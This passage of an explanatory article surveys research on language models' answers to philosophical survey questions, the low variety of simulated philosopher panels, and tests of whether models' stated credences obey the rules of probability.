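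A newer test, *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026), ran each model five times at default temperature. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Grok 3. The table shows some of the results the post's author considered notable.

| Position | Model answers | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| There is a priori knowledge | 100% | 73% |
| There is a hard problem of consciousness | 90% | 62% |
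| Society should revise its racial categories | 83% | 32% |
| Deflationary realism about what exists | 83% | 28% |

(The hard problem is to explain why physical processes come with experience. Deflationary realists think that questions about what exists have answers, but not deep ones.) On the first two questions, the models exaggerated a majority view among philosophers. On the other two, they converged on a position that was not the most popular among philosophers, so the perfect match of January 2025 did not hold for every question in the longer survey. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also took only the closed box in every run of Newcomb's problem. The author picked out striking results, which probably make models look more different from philosophers than the full set would.

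The pooled percentages also don't show how answers vary between models. A figure of 83 percent could mean that most models gave that answer every time, or that every model gave it most of the time. Models do not agree on everything. In a comment on the post, a reader described an exchange in which GPT-5 defended moral realism and Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism, until Opus conceded.

### Why the models might agree

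The models may have been trained on the survey. Bourget and Chalmers's paper has been online since November 2021, and its PhilPapers page records more than 52,000 downloads. A model that repeated the survey's most popular answers would match philosophers on all 24 of the unanimous questions from January 2025. But it would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and most models do not.

Models also converge on questions with no well-known survey behind them. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compares how people and models divide ownership of an object between those who contributed to it. In one scenario, someone makes an iron sword from another person's material. One group of people gave the maker about 14 points on average and a larger group gave about 70, while the models' answers clustered around 70. In another scenario, some people divided ownership nearly equally and others gave everything to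 the purchaser, while the models' answers converged on an unequal division between the two. Recall of published results is unlikely to explain this convergence. In some other cases, people agreed but the models split into separate groups.

Shared training text is a better explanation of the overall pattern. Developers train their models on much the same books, encyclopedias and web pages, in which some positions appear more often or with better arguments. If this material reflected the philosophers' split on free will, a model that picks the likeliest answer would still choose compatibilism every time. Models also read far more than professional philosophy. Taking one box is popular in online "rationalist" communities, whose members write a great deal about Newcomb's problem, and Freeborn notes that the models' answers resemble the views of rationalists and effective altruists. (Effective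 altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good.)

*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) reports a similar leaning in ten configurations of seven models. When asked which jobs are morally best, the models typically gave conventional, noncommittal answers. When the prompt added that people disagree but the model should pick an answer, they gave answers typical of effective altruists. The leaning therefore appeared only when the prompt required a choice, as survey prompts do.

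Post-training could produce agreement by teaching models particular views, most plausibly on moral and political questions that human raters care about. *MillStone* (2025) lists debated issues on which every model tested took the same side. Support averaged 100 percent for vegetarianism and 99 percent for medical aid in dying, and opposition to the death penalty averaged 82 percent. Raters are much less likely to have rewarded a view about whether the content of thoughts depends on the outside world, yet all five models in January 2025 gave the same answer to that question too. Post-training also tends to push probabilities towards the extremes, which could produce agreement by strengthening whatever lead a position already had, including on questions that raters never saw.

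Differences between developers' models become more visible when the models have to act. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of requests that would break a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. If post-training were the main source of the models' shared moral views, we would expect it to make their conduct similar too. Post-training may instead teach each model its developer's rules of behaviour while leaving the models' shared answers to abstract questions mostly unchanged.

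The remaining explanation is that the models weigh the arguments in similar ways. Able reasoners who have read the same arguments might reach the same conclusions, and their agreement would then be some evidence that those conclusions are right. But philosophers have read most of the same arguments and remain divided. In the 2020 survey, 70 percent of them thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. The short justifications that models give also reveal little about whether they weighed the arguments. DeepSeek-R1 supported atheism by citing a lack of empirical evidence, but a model that had assessed this argument and one that had only read it often would both be expected to cite it.

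### Separating the explanations

The easiest explanation to test is that models remember the survey. A researcher could write 40 new questions, have a panel of philosophers answer them in private, and keep those that divide the panel about as much as the survey's questions divided the profession. If models agree much less on the new questions, familiarity with the old ones probably caused some of the agreement. If they agree just as much, remembering the published results cannot be the main cause.

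The new questions could also show whether models respond to arguments or to popularity. The researcher would supply arguments for both sides and independently vary which side has the stronger argument, as judged by the panel, and which side most philosophers are said to take. For example, a model might have an average credence of 0.80 in a claim when both factors favour it. If reversing the reported majority lowers the credence to 0.45, but reversing the strength of the arguments lowers it only to 0.75, the model is mostly deferring to the majority. Some deference is reasonable, since expert opinion is evidence, but models that all defer to the same majority give no independent support to its view.

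To isolate the effect of post-training, the researcher would put the questions to several base models and their post-trained versions. The base models' prompt would include a few completed questions to show the format. If the base models spread their probability over compatibilism, libertarianism and no free will in roughly the philosophers' proportions, and the post-trained models put nearly all of it on compatibilism, that would suggest post-training sharpened an existing preference. If the base models favour libertarianism and the post-trained models favour compatibilism, that would suggest it changed the preference. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a smaller scale, with two versions of Llama.

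The influence of shared text is the most expensive to measure because it requires training new models. A developer could train two small models on the same general text, but give one mostly compatibilist writing on free will and the other mostly libertarian writing, with arguments that the panel rates as equally strong. If each model favors the view that was more common in its training text, frequency is enough to produce a preference. But small models may be poor at weighing arguments, so the result would be weaker evidence about the largest models.

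## Asking models to answer as particular philosophers

Researchers also use language models to predict a particular philosopher's answers from a description of that philosopher, such as where they work and what they specialise in. If the philosopher specialises in the philosophy of religion, "Accept: theism" is a sensible prediction even if the model's own credence in theism is 10 percent. Researchers can check the prediction, unlike the model's own view of theism, because the philosopher has answered the same question.

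Models can use a philosopher's writing to predict their answers. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) trained GPT-3 further on Daniel Dennett's works and compared its answers to ten questions with Dennett's own. Few philosophers have published as much as Dennett, so studies of whole groups rely on short profiles instead. Social scientists call using models as stand-ins for survey respondents "silicon sampling".

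### A simulated panel of 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the profiles of 277 philosophers who had made their PhilPapers Survey answers public. Each prompt listed a philosopher's university, doctorate, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests, followed by one of the survey's 100 questions. The researchers tested six models and a further-trained version of one of them, all at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token.

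They scored "reject" as 0, "lean against" as 0.25, "agnostic" as 0.5, "lean toward" as 0.75 and "accept" as 1. On this scale, the variance of the answers to a question is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 if half accept and half reject. The table shows the average variance per question and the strongest correlation between any item in the profiles and any philosophical view.

| Source | Share of answers present | Variance per question | Strongest link |
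|---|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 19% | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 67% | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63% | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models'. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every simulated philosopher. The size of the gap depends on how questions with several options are coded. On their project page, Shi and Haupt use the most popular option for each of these questions instead of the most disputed one, and report a variance of 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models.

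Shi and Haupt conclude that models create an artificial consensus where philosophers disagree. This fairly describes the simulated panel, but it doesn't show that the models' estimates of how much philosophers disagree are wrong.

### Why good predictions can lack variety

Suppose 100 philosophers have identical profiles, and 60 of them accept physicalism while 40 reject it. Their answers have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that estimates the split exactly and always gives the most likely answer will write "accept" 100 times. It will be correct for 60 of the philosophers, and its answers will have a variance of 0. If it wrote "accept" at random 60 percent of the time, its answers would vary as much as the philosophers' answers, but it would be correct for only 52 of them on average (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

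Suppose the survey also includes 100 philosophers with a different specialism, of whom 40 accept physicalism and 60 reject it. The model that names the most likely answer writes "accept" for everyone in the original group and "reject" for everyone in the new one. The overall variance of its answers is then 0.25, the same as the philosophers'. But the correlation between specialism and view is 1 in its answers and only 0.2 among the philosophers. So this way of answering can remove disagreement within a group, exaggerate the differences between groups, or both. Shi and Haupt found both low variance and strong links, which is what we would expect if the models were naming the most likely answers.

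Predictions from ordinary statistical methods also vary less than people's actual answers. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, predicted people's answers to a Taiwanese election survey from their demographic details and their answers to other questions. The predictions of three language models had 67 to 85 percent of the standard deviation of the actual answers. Those of a random forest, a standard method trained on about 960 of the respondents, had 72 percent and were more accurate than those of any of the language models. The predictions of a regression that used only demographic details had 38 percent.

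If we convert Shi and Haupt's variances to standard deviations, their models kept 65 to 83 percent, almost the same range as in Taiwan. By this standard the simulated philosophers may even vary too much. For a predictor that minimises squared error,

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of predictions}}{\text{standard deviation of answers}} = \sqrt{\text{share of variance the profile explains}}$$

If a philosopher's profile explained 15 percent of the variance in the answers, the best predictions would have only 39 percent of the answers' standard deviation. When a model's predictions have 65 percent or more, they probably vary more between profiles than the profiles justify.

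Raising the temperature might not restore the missing disagreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had a model answer 100 opinion questions as various personas, 50 times for each pairing of persona and question. The model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 percent of the pairings. As the title suggests, a model may correctly say that 60 percent of a group accepts a view and still write "accept" almost every time it answers as a member. A researcher who wants a realistic panel could ask the model for the percentage and have a program use it to draw the individual answers.

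Simulated answers can lose much more variation than they do in philosophy. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated Singaporeans' answers to the World Values Survey had only about 24 percent of the standard deviation of real answers. On eight questions, seven of them about ethical norms, every simulated person gave the same answer. The simulated answers about homosexuality had about 70 percent of the real standard deviation, which suggests that the models had learned which moral question divides Singaporeans.

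### Specialists and stereotypes

Shi and Haupt report that the strongest link between background and view in the full 2020 survey (0.29) was between specialising in metaphysics and heavyweight realism, the view that questions about what exists have deep, objective answers. In GPT-5.1's simulation, the strongest link (0.93) was between specialising in the philosophy of biology and the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism.

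The contrast between 0.29 and 0.93 overstates the difference. Chance produces stronger correlations in small samples, and the strongest correlation among the 277 philosophers was 0.57. The figure of 0.29 also looks too low for the full survey, since PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, a list of results from the 2009 survey, gives a correlation of 0.351 between specialising in the philosophy of religion and theism.

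GPT-5.1 exaggerated a real link between specializing in the philosophy of religion and endorsing theism. According to Shi and Haupt, 77.8 percent of these specialists endorsed theism in 2020, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. They count GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.88 as an accurate reflection of this pattern, but only its direction is accurate. A model that gave the most likely answer for each person would label every specialist a theist and everyone else an atheist, which would produce a correlation of 1. GPT-5.1 could therefore have encoded the true percentages and still produced a figure close to 0.88.

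The same explanation does not work for the philosophy of biology. In the 2020 survey, about 17 percent of all respondents accepted the biological view of personal identity and about 40 percent accepted the psychological view, on which a person continues to exist through memory and other mental connections. Among the 277 philosophers, specialists in the philosophy of biology favoured the biological view by 11 percentage points more than others did. Adding 11 points to the 17 percent would still leave the psychological view as their most likely answer. Yet in the four models with a significant effect, the difference averaged 43 points.

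The models may be matching words, since "philosophy of biology" resembles "biological view" even though the field is mostly about evolution, genes and organisms, not what makes someone the same person over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's strongest link, at 0.82, was between specialising in logic and logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. In another case the models exaggerated a real difference. Specialists in ancient philosophy favoured an Aristotelian account of practical reason by 26 points more than others did in the 2020 survey, and the gap averaged 69 points in the simulations.

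Shi and Haupt call some of these links spurious, but their sample has fewer than five specialists in each disputed case, too few to show that no link exists. PhilPapers gives a correlation of 0.124 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view in 2009. "Greatly exaggerated" is therefore a safer description than "spurious". The exaggeration is concentrated in particular links, since the average strength over all pairings of background and view was between 0.08 and 0.09 in the models and about 0.10 among the philosophers.

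### Errors by field

To measure accuracy, Shi and Haupt calculated the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual answers. An error of 0.25 is equivalent to being one step out on the scale, for instance predicting "accept" for someone who leans towards the view. These are some of the averages over all seven models:

| Field | Error |
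|---|---|
| Philosophy of science | 0.193 |
| Philosophy of language | 0.204 |
| Epistemology | 0.217 |
| Philosophy of mind | 0.219 |
| Metaphysics | 0.229 |
| Ethics | 0.234 |
| Applied ethics | 0.265 |
| Logic | 0.266 |
| Philosophy of religion | 0.368 |

Shi and Haupt suggest that models do well where professional consensus exists and badly where personal conviction matters. But a model's error can be low just because the philosophers gave similar answers. If a model predicted the philosophers' average answer for everyone, its error would equal the standard deviation of their answers. On the question of which beings are conscious, where the philosophers almost all agreed, that error would be about 0.04, and the models' error was 0.114. On arguments for theism, which divided the philosophers most, it would be about 0.41, and the models' error was 0.452. On both questions, the models did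 worse than someone who ignored the profiles and always guessed the average.

The error also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the philosophy of religion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 0.19, GPT-5.1 0.38 and Llama 0.69. Llama would have done better by answering "agnostic" for every philosopher, since that answer is never more than 0.5 from the correct answer.

### The missing answers

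About 81 percent of the possible human answers are missing. The philosophers answered 19 questions each on average, so a typical question has about 53 human answers. If philosophers tend to skip questions on which they have no firm view, those who answer will be more divided than the whole group, and this will account for some of the gap in variance. Comparing the models with the philosophers only where both answered would remove this problem.

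Missing answers cast more doubt on Shi and Haupt's findings about how views correlate. Among philosophers, physicalists tend to be atheists, and Shi and Haupt tested whether the models reproduced such patterns by comparing the models' correlations between every pair of questions with the philosophers'. The two sets barely matched, with the models scoring between 0.04 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But if each philosopher had answered a random 19 percent of the questions, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair. A correlation from ten people has a standard error of about 0.33, so even a perfect simulation would match the measured correlations poorly. The overlap was probably larger than ten, because some people answer far more questions than others, but it cannot have exceeded 53 on average.

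The simulated panels do have lower variance, despite these objections. It appears under both codings, and studies of other populations have also found it. The objections also don't explain a few stereotyped links between views, which are too strong to result from naming the most likely answer. The evidence that models misunderstand how philosophers' views fit together is much weaker, and the low variance gives no reason to think that models believe philosophers agree.

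### Training a model on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to improve Llama's simulations with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They made 3,434 pairs from the answers of 226 philosophers. In each pair, the preferred reply was the philosopher's actual answer and the rejected reply was its opposite, such as "reject" for "accept".

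After training, the model's mix of strong and weak correlations between questions was closer to the philosophers', and a measure of the mismatch fell from 0.155 to 0.062. The model improved only slightly at reproducing which questions correlate with each other, with its score rising from 0.064 to 0.083. The variance of its answers per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

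Despite the reduced variety, prediction error fell from 0.69 to 0.32 in the philosophy of religion and from 0.54 to 0.25 in applied ethics, although it rose somewhat in logic and the philosophy of science. If profiles are a weak guide to a person's views, a model that learns from real answers should rely on them less and give the majority answer more often. But the trained model also answered "agnostic" more often, which would reduce large errors even if the model had learned nothing more about philosophers.

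The training method may itself have contributed to the loss. Suppose 60 percent of the philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 40 percent reject it. In the ideal case, direct preference optimisation changes the model's odds of "accept" as follows:

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A smaller *β* lets training move the model further from its starting point. Shi and Haupt set it to 0.1. If 60 percent of philosophers accept a view, this setting multiplies the model's odds of answering "accept" by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that began undecided would end with a probability of 98 percent for "accept". The method therefore rewards exaggerating a majority, though the short training run may not have gone that far.

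A model trained simply to predict people's answers would ideally give "accept" a probability of 60 percent instead. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models this way on three large opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical diversity of answers came within 10 percent of the human level in all twelve combinations of model and survey. Smaller training sets sometimes made the match worse. A similar experiment on philosophers would have to sample the answers, because at a temperature of 0 even a model with exactly the right probabilities would always choose "accept".

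### Physicists and philosophers of science

*Can Machines Philosophize?* reaches a more favourable conclusion about simulated experts. It compares agreement ratings from 535 physicists and philosophers of science with ratings from a persona created for each of them. Each persona rated the same 30 statements as its human counterpart, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100 percent. Most statements concern scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, or instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction.

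The physicists' profiles gave their field, their years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, and basic or applied. The philosophers' profiles gave their position in the debate, such as structural realism, so the model's task was closer to applying a stated view than to predicting one. The main model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which could not have memorised the survey's results because OpenAI released it before the survey was published.

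The machines' mean rating of a statement differed from the human mean by an average of 8.4 percentage points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, the gap ranged from 0.3 points for "Electrons exist" to 24.6 for a statement that general relativity is a tool rather than a revelation of nature's underlying order. Repeating the physicists' test gave an average gap of 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano.

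The models gave less realist answers than the people did. The realism score is a respondent's average agreement with 14 realist statements minus their average agreement with 8 instrumentalist ones. The models scored 7.7 points lower than the physicists and 5.6 points lower than the philosophers. Their answers were also more coherent, by 7.7 and 5.0 points respectively on a scale from 0 to 50. The paper suggests, as a provocation, that this might make them better philosophers than humans.

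However, the coherence score is 50 minus the typical spread of a respondent's ratings, so someone who rated every statement at 50 percent would get the highest score. The models' ratings tended towards the middle of the scale, while people often used the ends. The standard deviation of the models' ratings of a statement was 14.7 points smaller than the human figure for physicists and 12.2 points smaller for philosophers. Some of the models' extra coherence may therefore come from their moderate ratings. Such ratings would also lower the realism score of a group that mostly agrees with realism.

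Both studies found less variety among simulated experts than among real ones, which is compatible with the similar averages in *Can Machines Philosophize?*. Suppose six physicists rate a statement at 100 percent and four rate it at 0. Ten personas that each rate it at 60 percent would match the average exactly but show none of the disagreement. With the PhilPapers options, ten personas that each choose "accept" would get the average wrong too.

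The answer format may also explain why the studies disagree about differences between groups. Shi and Haupt's models exaggerated some differences between specialisms, whereas the simulated physicists and philosophers differed less than real ones, with physicists more realist by 2.3 points instead of 4.3. When a model must choose an option, a slight tendency can become a complete division between groups, but a rating lets the model express that tendency by moving a few points from the middle.

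Neither study asked for the probability that a particular person holds a view. A model could give each of 100 philosophers with the same profile a 60 percent probability of accepting physicalism, which would reflect their disagreement without requiring a guess about who accepts it. Researchers could also check the calibration of these probabilities against the philosophers' own answers. Good calibration would show that the model can predict what philosophers think, but not that it can judge whether physicalism is true.

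## Checking the numbers against the rules of probability

There is no answer key for a model's own credence in physicalism, but the rules of probability limit how that credence can relate to the model's credences in other claims. Its credences in physicalism and in the denial of physicalism should add up to 1, and its credence in the combination of physicalism and atheism should be no higher than its credence in physicalism.

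### Four tests

The simplest test is whether a model's credences in moral realism and in its denial add up to 100 percent. The same rule applies to a longer list of answers if exactly one of them must be true. "There is no god", "there is exactly one god" and "there are several gods" form such a list, so credences of 85, 15 and 10 percent are incoherent. Credences in theism, atheism and agnosticism need not add up to 100 percent, because agnosticism is usually an attitude to the question rather than a third way the world could be.

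A conjunction cannot be more likely than either of its parts, so a model's credence that God exists and moral realism is true should not exceed its credence that God exists. More generally, a claim cannot be more likely than anything it implies. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theory researcher at Redwood Research, gives an example from Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, which implies taking only the closed box. A model's credence that one should take only the closed box should therefore be at least as high as its credence in evidential decision theory.

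The most demanding of the four tests uses the law of total probability, the rule that split a Claude model's credence in being a moral patient into the case where it is conscious and the case where it isn't. Suppose a model states a credence of 20 percent that God exists, 90 percent in moral realism if God exists, and 50 percent in moral realism if God doesn't. Its overall credence in moral realism should then be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 58 percent. If it states 70 percent when asked directly, the four numbers conflict. The model could remove the conflict by lowering the 70 to 58, raising its credence in God to 50 percent, or raising its credence in moral realism if God doesn't exist to 65 percent, but the test doesn't show which change would be right.

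### What incoherence costs

Suppose a model gives 60 percent both to moral realism and to its denial, and treats its credences as fair prices for de Finetti's tickets, each of which pays $1 if its claim is true. It will buy both tickets for a total of $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not moral realism is true. If it gave each claim 40 percent, it would sell both tickets for a total of 80 cents and owe $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it.

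The size of the guaranteed loss can serve as a measure of incoherence, an idea that *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the largest profit that someone betting against a model could guarantee per dollar staked. They show that it equals

$$\min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \max_i |p_i - q_i|$$

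where the *p<sub>i</sub>* are the model's stated probabilities and *q* ranges over all coherent sets. In words, it is the distance to the nearest coherent set, judged by the number that has to move furthest. For 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, so the measure is 0.1.

Another argument for coherence is based on accuracy rather than betting. Each credence's error is its squared distance from the truth, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 0.6 in moral realism and 0.6 in its negation have a total error of 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not moral realism is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.50 in both cases, so they are more accurate either way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite a proof by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that for every incoherent set of credences,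 some coherent set has a lower total error whichever claims are true.

If a model's stated credences are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, but they can be coherent whatever opinion the model starts from. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

### From GPT-4 to current models

Even before chat assistants became the usual test subjects, researchers disagreed about whether language models have coherent credences. Betz and Richardson argued in 2023 that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief, but their evidence came from models trained on carefully designed artificial texts.

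Zhu and Griffiths tested four general-purpose models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of various combinations. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should always give zero, for example

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

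All four models deviated from zero in the way people do, with totals close to zero when a formula added as many probabilities as it subtracted and further away when it didn't. The larger models deviated less, as did models at a temperature of 0, but none was fully coherent.

To explain the pattern, Zhu and Griffiths favour a theory of human judgement in which people mentally sample *N* cases and combine them with a prior expectation centred on 50 percent. If *θ* is the underlying probability and *β* is the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

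$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With *N* = 6 and *β* = 1, an underlying probability of 20 percent becomes 27.5 percent, and 80 percent becomes 72.5 percent. These still add up to 100, so comparing a claim with its denial cannot reveal a pull towards the middle. Comparing three rival answers can, because underlying probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent become 27.5, 35 and 50, which add up to 112.5. A model that hedges on every philosophical question could therefore pass the two-answer test but fail the three-answer one.

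Later results suggest this is a real risk. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two systems, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, on questions where exactly one of three labels applied. Both systems gave "A or B" a lower probability than the sum of their separate probabilities for A and B. The gap was 14 points for Jev and 4 for Qwen. Several of Jev's failures were larger than its failure on negation.

Simple errors have become rarer. In *OptimismBench* (2026), when tested in English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5 percent of cases and Mistral Large in 10 percent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that the probabilities seven current models gave to rival possibilities typically summed to within 2 percentage points of 100.

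Some models had more trouble with the law of total probability. Potash gave the models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources and their reports on whether a factory would close. In separate calls, the models stated the probability of closure, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was careful and if it was careless. The gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the other three averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but was much larger for weaker models. It was close to zero when the task was a plain calculation and largest when the records described reliability only in words and the claim had several parts. Philosophical questions are more like those harder items because they don't come with numbers.

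Within every model, larger gaps also went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Still, a large gap on a philosophical question would be a good reason to distrust the numbers, though a small gap would not show that they were accurate. Potash found no general rule for choosing between the two answers. When the gap was large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

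### Separate calls, joint answers and the word "if"

Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, but models can look far more coherent when they give all the numbers at once. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events, such as whether a stock's next-day return would fall within a certain range. With one event per call, their measure of incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one reply, its incoherence fell to about what rounding alone would produce.

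Averaging repeated answers reduced incoherence only slightly, because 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same in all five runs. Its answers to separate questions were stable but slightly inconsistent with each other. Irrelevant remarks from the user could also increase incoherence, and the increases were largest when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of "around 70%". The model presumably moved some answers towards optimism or 70 percent without adjusting the others to match.

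A joint answer is useful for getting a set of credences about free will, but it is weaker evidence that the model has one settled view, because the model can adjust the last number to fit the earlier ones. Users ask about free will, determinism and moral responsibility in different conversations, so researchers need separate calls to check whether the answers users get are compatible.

Another difficulty with the total-probability test is how to ask for the probability of one claim given another. The obvious wording is "How likely is it that, if God exists, moral realism is true?" *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) found that ratings of such "if" sentences can reflect more than the conditional probability. The study gave four open models 144 statements of the form "If A, then B". In one task, the models were told to suppose A and rate the probability of B. In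 others, they rated the probability or acceptability of the whole statement.

Ratings of the whole sentence rose with the conditional probability, but for most of the models they also depended on whether A was relevant to B. Even after allowing for the conditional probability, Qwen 2.5 72B rated sentences about 30 points higher when A supported B than when the two were unrelated. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 1 point. People also dislike irrelevant conditionals. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd however reliable the TV is. A low rating for "if penguins are birds, then moral realism is true" would therefore be poor evidence of incoherence. A safer wording is "Suppose that God exists. How likely is moral realism?"

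### Rewording a claim and comparing related claims

A model is *consistent* if it gives a claim the same credence however the claim is worded. It is *coherent* if its credences in different claims together obey the rules of probability. A model that gives 60 percent to moral realism and 60 percent to its denial under every wording is consistent but incoherent. Another model might give moral realism and its denial 70 and 30 percent under one wording and 50 and 50 under another, which is coherent within each wording but inconsistent between them.

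A model that gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same claim breaks a rule of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* includes this rule among its Dutch-book tests. The other rules relate the probabilities of claims, so they don't apply if a model's probabilities attach to the descriptions instead.

In practice it helps to separate the two problems, because they have different remedies. Potash used three wordings for some questions and estimated the part of the gap that remained under all of them:

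$$(\text{persistent gap})^2 = \text{average of } \bar{r}^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

Here *r̄* is a question's average gap over the three wordings, and *σ*² is the variance between wordings. The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging over three wordings. The table gives the results in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent. The columns use different kinds of average, so values are best compared within a column.

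| Model | Average gap | Noise from wording | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's seems to persist across wordings, so averaging over wordings should help GLM more. However, the 95 percent intervals for the persistent gaps overlap (0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini and 0 to 0.25 for GLM). The persistent errors mostly differed from question to question, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove them.

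### Consistency as a sign of philosophical competence

Oesterheld's preliminary experiment tested whether more consistent models are also more competent at philosophy. It used LMCA, a collection of arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has 1,461 arguments against 560 texts, and that the researcher Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments. The philosophical conclusions have no answer key, but a model's ratings of the arguments can be compared with the experts'. The experiment therefore measured competence as agreement with a small group of experts about which arguments are good.

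Oesterheld had models reword arguments, approved 398 of the results by hand, and collected 20 to 40 ratings of each version from the models under test. If the two versions have average ratings *x̄* and *ȳ* and variances *s<sub>x</sub>*² and *s<sub>y</sub>*² over *n* ratings each, the estimated inconsistency for that pair is

$$\frac{(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 - (s_x^2 + s_y^2)/n}{V}$$

where *V* is the variance of the model's ratings over the whole collection. The subtraction is necessary because chance alone would make the averages differ a little. Suppose the averages are 0.60 and 0.50, both standard deviations are 0.20, and *n* is 20. The squared difference is 0.010, of which 0.004 is the expected contribution of chance. If *V* is 0.05, the inconsistency is 0.12. Dividing by *V* stops a model from scoring well by giving nearly every argument the same rating.

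Across 32 models, those that were less consistent also tended to agree less with the experts. The correlation was 0.38 (*p* = 0.03) without one extremely inconsistent model and 0.19 (*p* = 0.30) with it. Even the stronger correlation may arise because more capable models are better at both tasks, in which case consistency would be weak evidence of philosophical skill in particular. A reader who had studied consistency on other questions commented on Oesterheld's post that it clearly rises with a model's general capability.

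Oesterheld's other comparison partly avoids this problem by keeping the model the same and varying the prompt and temperature. Across 116 random combinations for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between consistency and agreement with the experts was 0.24 (*p* = 0.0095), which means that differences in consistency account for about 6 percent of the variation in agreement. Across 105 combinations for Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03 (*p* = 0.78). Both measures were noisy, so the true relationship may be stronger, but for now consistency is a poor guide to which prompt makes a model a better judge of arguments.

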